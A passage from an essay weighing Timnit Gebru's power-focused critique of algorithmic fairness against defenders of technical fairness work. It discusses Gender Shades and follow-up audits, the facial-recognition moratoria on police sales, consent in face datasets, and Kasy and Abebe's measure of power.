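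If police stop people because of how they look, the clerk's impression may be a better guide to discrimination than people's own answers. Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to fit the process under study, such as how others see a person for racial profiling and how people identify themselves for voting. Some labels are also partly a result of unequal treatment. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may describe themselves as darker in later surveys. A researcher who compares outcomes by race would then be sorting people partly by what had already happened to them.

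They also object that fairness criteria treat racial groups as interchangeable. A gap of ten percentage points counts the same whether it hurts the group with more power or the one with less. A defender could reply that this symmetry is what equal treatment means, and that history can be considered later, when someone chooses a remedy. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means accepting that the criterion can't determine which gap matters most.

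Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories. They reject a proposal to replace them with groups that software would infer from patterns of segregation, because people still discriminate by race whatever categories researchers use. They also think well of audits like *Gender Shades*, which describe differences without aiming to equalize some statistic, although they note that *Gender Shades* treated gender with less care than race.

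Most of their advice is about measuring better. An engineer could document where labels came from and collect several measures of race without changing who owns the system. Their argument concerns power when they ask who does the classifying and for what purpose. They cite Rashida Richardson and colleagues' survey of 13 American jurisdictions that used predictive policing. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, and no choice of racial categories would have corrected those records.

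### The view from nowhere

Gebru writes in her chapter that "there are no such things as meritocracy and objectivity". She draws on feminist critics of "the view from nowhere". In an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, she credited the criticism to Donna Haraway, whose essay "Situated Knowledges" argues that everyone knows the world from a particular position. According to Brittle Paper's *Ethiopian-Born Computer Scientist Timnit Gebru's Debut Book Deep Unlearning Is Now Available* (2026), Gebru grew up believing that science and mathematics were reliably objective and safe from the injustices she saw elsewhere.

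Gebru's case against meritocracy rests largely on hiring. IBM once chose programmers with a test full of logic puzzles and mathematical trivia. Google dropped its brain-teasers after internal studies found no connection between them and success in the job. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". These examples show that employers measured merit badly, but not that merit doesn't exist. Google could only discover that its brain-teasers were useless by comparing the results with how people later performed. Gebru would answer that performance is compromised too, because people do worse in workplaces that are hostile to them. That is a reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally good at a job.

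The denial of objectivity is harder to defend, because it seems to apply to Gebru's own work. If no measurement is objective, why should Microsoft believe the finding in *Gender Shades* that its software failed on 20.8% of darker-skinned women? The paper itself recommends skin type as a way to "more objectively characterize datasets".

The apparent objectivity of *Gender Shades* was also part of its influence. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists and found that ethical concerns gained authority when people presented them as numbers or standard procedures, while colleagues often discounted concerns that came from personal experience. One engineer disliked a form for documenting models because two people might fill it in differently. Widder names *Gender Shades* among the work that has benefited from this preference. He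 found some interviewees through others, so the study can't show how common the attitude is. It still describes a problem for Gebru, because her figures persuade people who hold the view of science that she rejects.

Gebru's chapter contains a reply, in a long quotation from the education scholar Sarah Stitzlein, who redefines objectivity as something that scientists achieve "to the extent that responsibility in inquiry is fulfilled and expanded". They have to answer for the results of their work and admit that it is political. On this reading, Gebru denies that research can be neutral but keeps a standard by which some research is better. *Gender Shades* does well by that standard because it explains the choice of skin type, describes how the photographs were labelled, and states where its categories are crude.

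But responsibility isn't enough, because a conscientious team that listened to everyone affected could still miscount. The 20.8% is believable because someone who disagreed with Gebru about everything could have run the same photographs through the same software and got the same answer. Her chapter relies on this ordinary kind of objectivity. For example, she complains that geneticists who leave out African genomes make "erroneous claims", which assumes that a claim can be wrong whoever makes it.

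Gebru would do better to make the narrower claim that researchers' positions influence what they choose to measure but don't determine the answer. There is fair evidence for this. Before *Gender Shades*, a US government test of gender classifiers had used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten countries was in Africa or the Caribbean. *Gender Shades*, written by two Black women, then tested how well such classifiers worked on darker-skinned women. Other people could have run that test. A 2012 study had already found that face recognition systems used by police were less accurate for women and for Black people, though it reported the two results separately. In the interview with Navaroli, Gebru made the point in a form that doesn't require her to deny objectivity. She said that technology has no natural progression and that its direction depends on who gets the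 resources to carry out what they imagine.

Critics of quantification have also used it themselves. In 2019 Gebru complained that many academics were studying AI ethics "in the abstract". Birhane and colleagues tested a similar claim on papers from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2021. They analysed 526 papers, reading the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each. Two people independently coded 91% of the papers and agreed strongly.

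Birhane and colleagues classed 272 papers (52%) as concrete, meaning they dealt with actual uses or particular groups of people. Some 40% did not mention any effect of AI on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. But the share that mentioned no effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that engaged substantially with unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%. Gebru's complaint fairly described about half the field when she made it, but it was less accurate two years later.

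The coding also required judgement. Birhane and colleagues rated one paper "inadequate" because it used predictions of re-arrest to direct social services to people, with little attention to how those people would experience the criminal justice system. Another reader might have thought the project humane. Agreement between coders shows that they applied the same definitions, which are published, so critics can dispute them. The scheme also has no category for power. It records whether a paper deals with unequal harm, so a paper that only rebalanced a dataset to help a named group could receive the highest rating.

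## How do defenders of technical fairness work answer?

Most researchers who defend technical fairness work respond to the general position that fairness depends on who holds power, without naming Gebru. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) are an exception, because in *Fair Enough* they offer their research as help with a regulation she proposed. The defenders are not a separate camp from Gebru, since some of their best evidence comes from Joy Buolamwini, who wrote *Gender Shades* with her, and Deborah Raji, who wrote *Saving Face* with both of them.

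### A second audit of the same products

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, examined what companies do after an audit names them. In August 2018 they repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They also tested products from Amazon and the much smaller Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified.

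| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The three companies in the first audit also cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not improve results for darker-skinned women by making results worse for other people.

Amazon and Kairos are not a true control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The timing is better evidence, and it makes it hard to believe that the audit played no part. The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs.

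IBM's response also shows why outside auditors are useful. The company reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the faces that its software classified with more than 99% confidence.

But the audits measured how well software labels gender, while police mainly want to match a face to an identity. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. More accurate matching would also not have settled whether police should have the software.

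### Police sales since June 2020

The companies changed course within a week, during nationwide protests against police brutality after the killing of George Floyd. The privacy organisation EPIC listed the decisions in *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). IBM announced on Monday 8 June that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. On Wednesday, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year and asked Congress for stronger rules. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed it.

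The audits deserve some of the credit, but probably not most of it. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and Amazon kept selling facial recognition to police until the protests. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Back Away From Facial Recognition Amid Bias Concerns* noted that only IBM specifically cited bias, while Microsoft spoke of human rights and Amazon gave no particular reason. But campaigners had been using the findings for some time, and shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police. Most likely, the protests made companies respond to an argument that campaigners had drawn from the audits.

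Microsoft's promise was still in force in May 2026, when the company told customers that its facial recognition could not be used by or for a police department in the United States. Amazon says it has also kept its moratorium, well beyond the original year, but the promise is narrower than it first sounded. When Computer Weekly asked about possible use by the FBI, a spokesperson described a moratorium on police departments' use of the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations" and denied that Amazon had relaxed it. In 2024 Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported on a lawsuit in which a former employee alleges that Amazon sold Rekognition to British police. Amazon denies breaking its promise.

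Each company wrote its own promise and decides what it covers, as one would expect from Gebru's argument. A later decision by Microsoft fits her view even better. In 2022, the company announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it was withdrawing the feature that inferred people's gender and age from their faces, even though it had cut the gender classifier's error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5% in 2018.

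### Choices that formal work brings into the open

Suppose a city has one housing subsidy and two families. Family A has a 90% chance of eviction, which the subsidy would cut to 80%. Family B has a 40% chance, which it would cut to 10%. If the city wants as few evictions as possible, it should help family B, because that lowers the expected number of evictions by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for family A. If it wants to reduce the risk facing the worst-off family, it should help family A. A caseworker told to "help the neediest" might never notice that these goals conflict, but a programmer has to specify one of them in the code.

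Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend technical work in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. Their co-authors Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had helped prove one of the impossibility results about fairness criteria. The group accepts much of the criticism and rejects the idea that technology alone can fix injustice, but thinks computing can support larger reforms in four roles, each with its own risk.

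"Roles for Computing in Social Change" says computing can serve as a "formalizer", because someone has to specify a goal that the public can then argue about. For example, American judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider whether a defendant will flee or commit violence before trial. Some risk tools instead predict any missed court date, including one missed for lack of a bus. Critics could identify that substitution because the developers had to define what the tool predicts. But developers may choose whatever is easy to measure, and people may then judge individual defendants instead of the bail system.

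Computing can also be a diagnostic, and Abebe and colleagues give *Gender Shades* as an example. They think fairness criteria are better understood as ways of detecting a problem than as solutions to it. But even a good diagnostic can become a target. American employment regulators treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of another's as strong evidence of discrimination, and some employers now aim for 80% and neglect other kinds of discrimination.

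Researchers play the role of "rebuttal" when they explain what computers cannot do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement once planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing scholars told the agency that no method could measure this reliably, and it later abandoned the plan. This case supports the defenders because technical expertise helped stop a system that Gebru would also say nobody should build.

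Critics who say a system doesn't work risk inviting someone to fix it. Abebe and colleagues quote Kevin Haggerty, who wrote of opponents who say camera surveillance doesn't work that "one wonders if they would be thrilled if it did". They credit Nabil Hassein with first pointing out in public that making facial recognition equally accurate for every race is a different project from keeping it away from the police.

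The last role is "synecdoche", in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but it probably reached more readers because it is also about algorithms. Attention to algorithms can also make an old problem look like a technical one. When a Finnish company had prisoners label data for an AI system, some commentators objected that cheap prison labour was nothing new.

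Gebru could accept all four roles and still ask who acts on the results. A city, for example, can publish its formula for housing subsidies without letting tenants change it. Abebe and colleagues concede that formal choices are not necessarily open or inclusive, and that society already understands problems such as homelessness well enough but lacks the will to solve them. Their defence shows that technical work can help people who are seeking power, but not that it gives them power.

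### Collecting faces with consent

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset caused a scandal because the people in its photographs had never agreed to take part. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024), the AI ethics researcher Alice Xiang argues that it is generally best for developers to collect new images for the purpose, so photographers and subjects know how the images will probably be used.

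She acknowledges the difficulty. Developers have to find willing people around the world, under different privacy laws, and many hire specialist companies to do it. Some of those companies have recruited people in questionable ways or treated the workers who label the images badly. If developers ask only for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity, they tend to get stiff pictures of people facing the camera at home. To avoid this, someone has to specify poses, lighting and backgrounds, and check each image. Smaller companies and most researchers can't afford to do this for billions of images.

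Lawsuits may also lead cautious companies to conclude that it is safer not to look for bias at all. People sued IBM under an Illinois law on biometric data over a collection of Flickr photographs it had built to reduce bias, and sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. Other collections of Flickr photographs that include people, such as the widely used COCO, were not built to reduce bias, yet they remained available and attracted no lawsuits.

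Getting consent is much more practical for test images than for training images. *Gender Shades* needed only 1,270 portraits, and an auditor could realistically ask and pay that many people. Training on images collected with consent might favour the largest companies, which can best afford it, and so worsen the concentration of power that worries Gebru.

Consent also has limits. A woman who gives her photograph to a dataset agrees to the use of her own face, but she can't agree on behalf of the people police will later search for. Xiang does not suggest otherwise. She compares AI to a mirror and says that even a perfect one would reflect an unjust society, so her remedies include policies on where AI may be used.

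### Standards that someone can test

An engineer can check whether two groups have equal false positive rates, and a regulator can require it, but it is much less clear how either would check whether power had shifted. This is probably the most practical objection to Gebru, and a recent review lends it some support. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 software engineering articles with 25 from the human sciences. They had planned to look in both sets of articles for ways to measure fairness, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it did not apply to that kind of work.

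Majumder and colleagues cite Gebru's proposal that companies should have to show that a technology is harmless before deploying it, and point out that someone then has to measure harm. They tested 30 fairness measures on seven datasets, found that the measures often disagreed, and sorted them into ten groups whose members behaved alike. A company could then report one measure from each relevant group instead of all 30.

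That would make a regulator's work easier, but someone would still have to choose among the ten. Majumder and colleagues also concede that software could pass every test and still entrench inequality, for instance if only a few rich organisations could afford the "fair" version.

A fairness standard can be testable and still be bad. The risk tool in the earlier example had false positive rates of 40% in group A and 10% in group B. Its owner could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 24 more people in group B, which would help nobody in group A. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. They object to the consequences of these constraints, so their argument doesn't depend on Gebru's views about power.

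Xiang warns that the US Supreme Court has moved towards forbidding different treatment by race, even when the aim is to undo past discrimination. Engineers often try to make a system fairer by setting a different threshold for each group, and a court could find that illegal.

Hiring software could pass a bias audit by rating men and women equally and still score candidates on things irrelevant to the job. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says that vendors routinely advertise their bias audits, but that he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, a candidate's score rose after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan co-wrote a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning, and he now describes writing it as an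 "exercise in disillusionment".

Some of Gebru and Denton's proposals would be fairly easy to test. An inspector can check whether a company documented its data or has evidence that its software measures what it is supposed to. Narayanan adds rights to an explanation and an appeal, which matter most when governments use software to accuse people of welfare fraud. A ban on police use is easier to enforce than most fairness criteria because it doesn't require calculating an error rate.

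The objection is more justified against the rest of their programme. Collective action and new sources of funding are ways to gain influence, but a court could not use them to decide whether a particular system was lawful. Gebru needs a separate account of what regulators should demand. Her proposal to put the burden of proof on companies is a start, but it does not specify how much harm is too much.

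### Measuring power

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe try to include power in the mathematics of fairness. They observe that most fairness criteria require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", where merit means whatever the decision-maker cares about. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would therefore be fair by definition, regardless of why some people had become less productive or what happened to those the employer rejected.

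They propose asking how an algorithm changes inequality among everyone it affects. For COMPAS, they estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores: the actual scores, the scores lowered by a point for Black defendants and raised by a point for white defendants, and the scores from an imaginary tool that predicted reoffending perfectly.

| | Precision, Black | Precision, white | Average days in jail, Black | Average days in jail, white |
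|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 |
| Actual scores | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 |

Precision becomes more equal with each row, so the tool gets fairer by that criterion. But the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first two rows, from 12.2 to 23.5 days. Kasy and Abebe say inequality between the groups grows at each step, though their figures show it falling slightly at the last step, to 23.0 days. Perfect prediction does increase inequality among defendants as a whole. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles of jail time grows from 25 days to 60, and the average stay by 13 days.

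To make these estimates, Kasy and Abebe assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received different scores more or less at random, which they admit is a strong assumption. The estimates could also be wrong if judges would treat a perfect tool differently from COMPAS. Still, the example shows how a system can meet a fairness criterion while increasing inequality.

Kasy and Abebe measure power by working backwards from decisions. Suppose a programme spends $100 on each person it helps. It helps Ann, who gains $50, and turns away Ben, who would have gained $200. If the programme maximises a weighted total of people's gains, minus its costs, then each dollar Ann gains must have a weight above 2, because 50 × 2 only just covers the $100 cost. Each dollar for Ben must have a weight below 0.5. The programme's decisions therefore give Ann's gains more than four times the weight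 of Ben's, even if its managers say otherwise. Kasy and Abebe call these weights implied welfare weights, and suggest that they reflect people's effective social power.

This is a useful way to expose favouritism, but it measures who benefits and leaves out Gebru's question of who decides. An owner could give poor people high weights and still refuse them any say. An auditor would also need data that the owner controls, and would have to decide which outcomes and people to count. Kasy and Abebe seem aware of the difference, because they also ask who owns the data and "who gets to do the treating", which their formula does not show.

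Later technical work has mostly avoided this question. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) builds on their ideas but assumes that the decision-maker already wants to reduce inequality, which removes the conflict between owners and everyone else. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), looks beyond isolated individuals to study how networks and rankings concentrate opportunity. It also offers statistical tests for small groups, where ordinary audits often mistake chance for bias, and these tests could improve intersectional audits like *Gender Shades*. But Ferrara uses "structural" to mean the connections between people in a system, not who owns it.

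### The remaining disagreement

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks fairness criteria are enough. Abebe and colleagues and Narayanan treat them as diagnostics, and Xiang wants limits on use as well as better data. Among the critics, Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that economic power dominates the development of algorithms, but he still considers technical reform important. He wants to combine it with work through the state, alternatives built at the edges of the industry, and efforts to replace existing institutions. Gebru has tried at least two of these, by calling for regulation and founding DAIR.

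They disagree about whether technical fixes help larger reforms or delay them. Balch thinks such fixes have largely failed because they don't change who holds power. Narayanan agrees that companies have adopted the language of fairness because it threatens them less than systemic change, but he says the claim that small improvements prevent bigger ones is hard to test. He also credits the movement with some real changes, such as Amazon scrapping its biased recruiting tool and British police altering a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He doubts either would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

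Audits seem to have had different effects in the two best-documented cases. Audits of facial analysis did not prevent stronger measures, since several American cities banned police use of facial recognition in the years after *Gender Shades*. In hiring, bias audits seem to have helped vendors avoid harder questions about whether their products work. Both kinds of audit compare results between groups, so the mathematics can't explain the difference. The reason may be that Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own test and published their findings, while the hiring vendors could decide what outsiders could examine.
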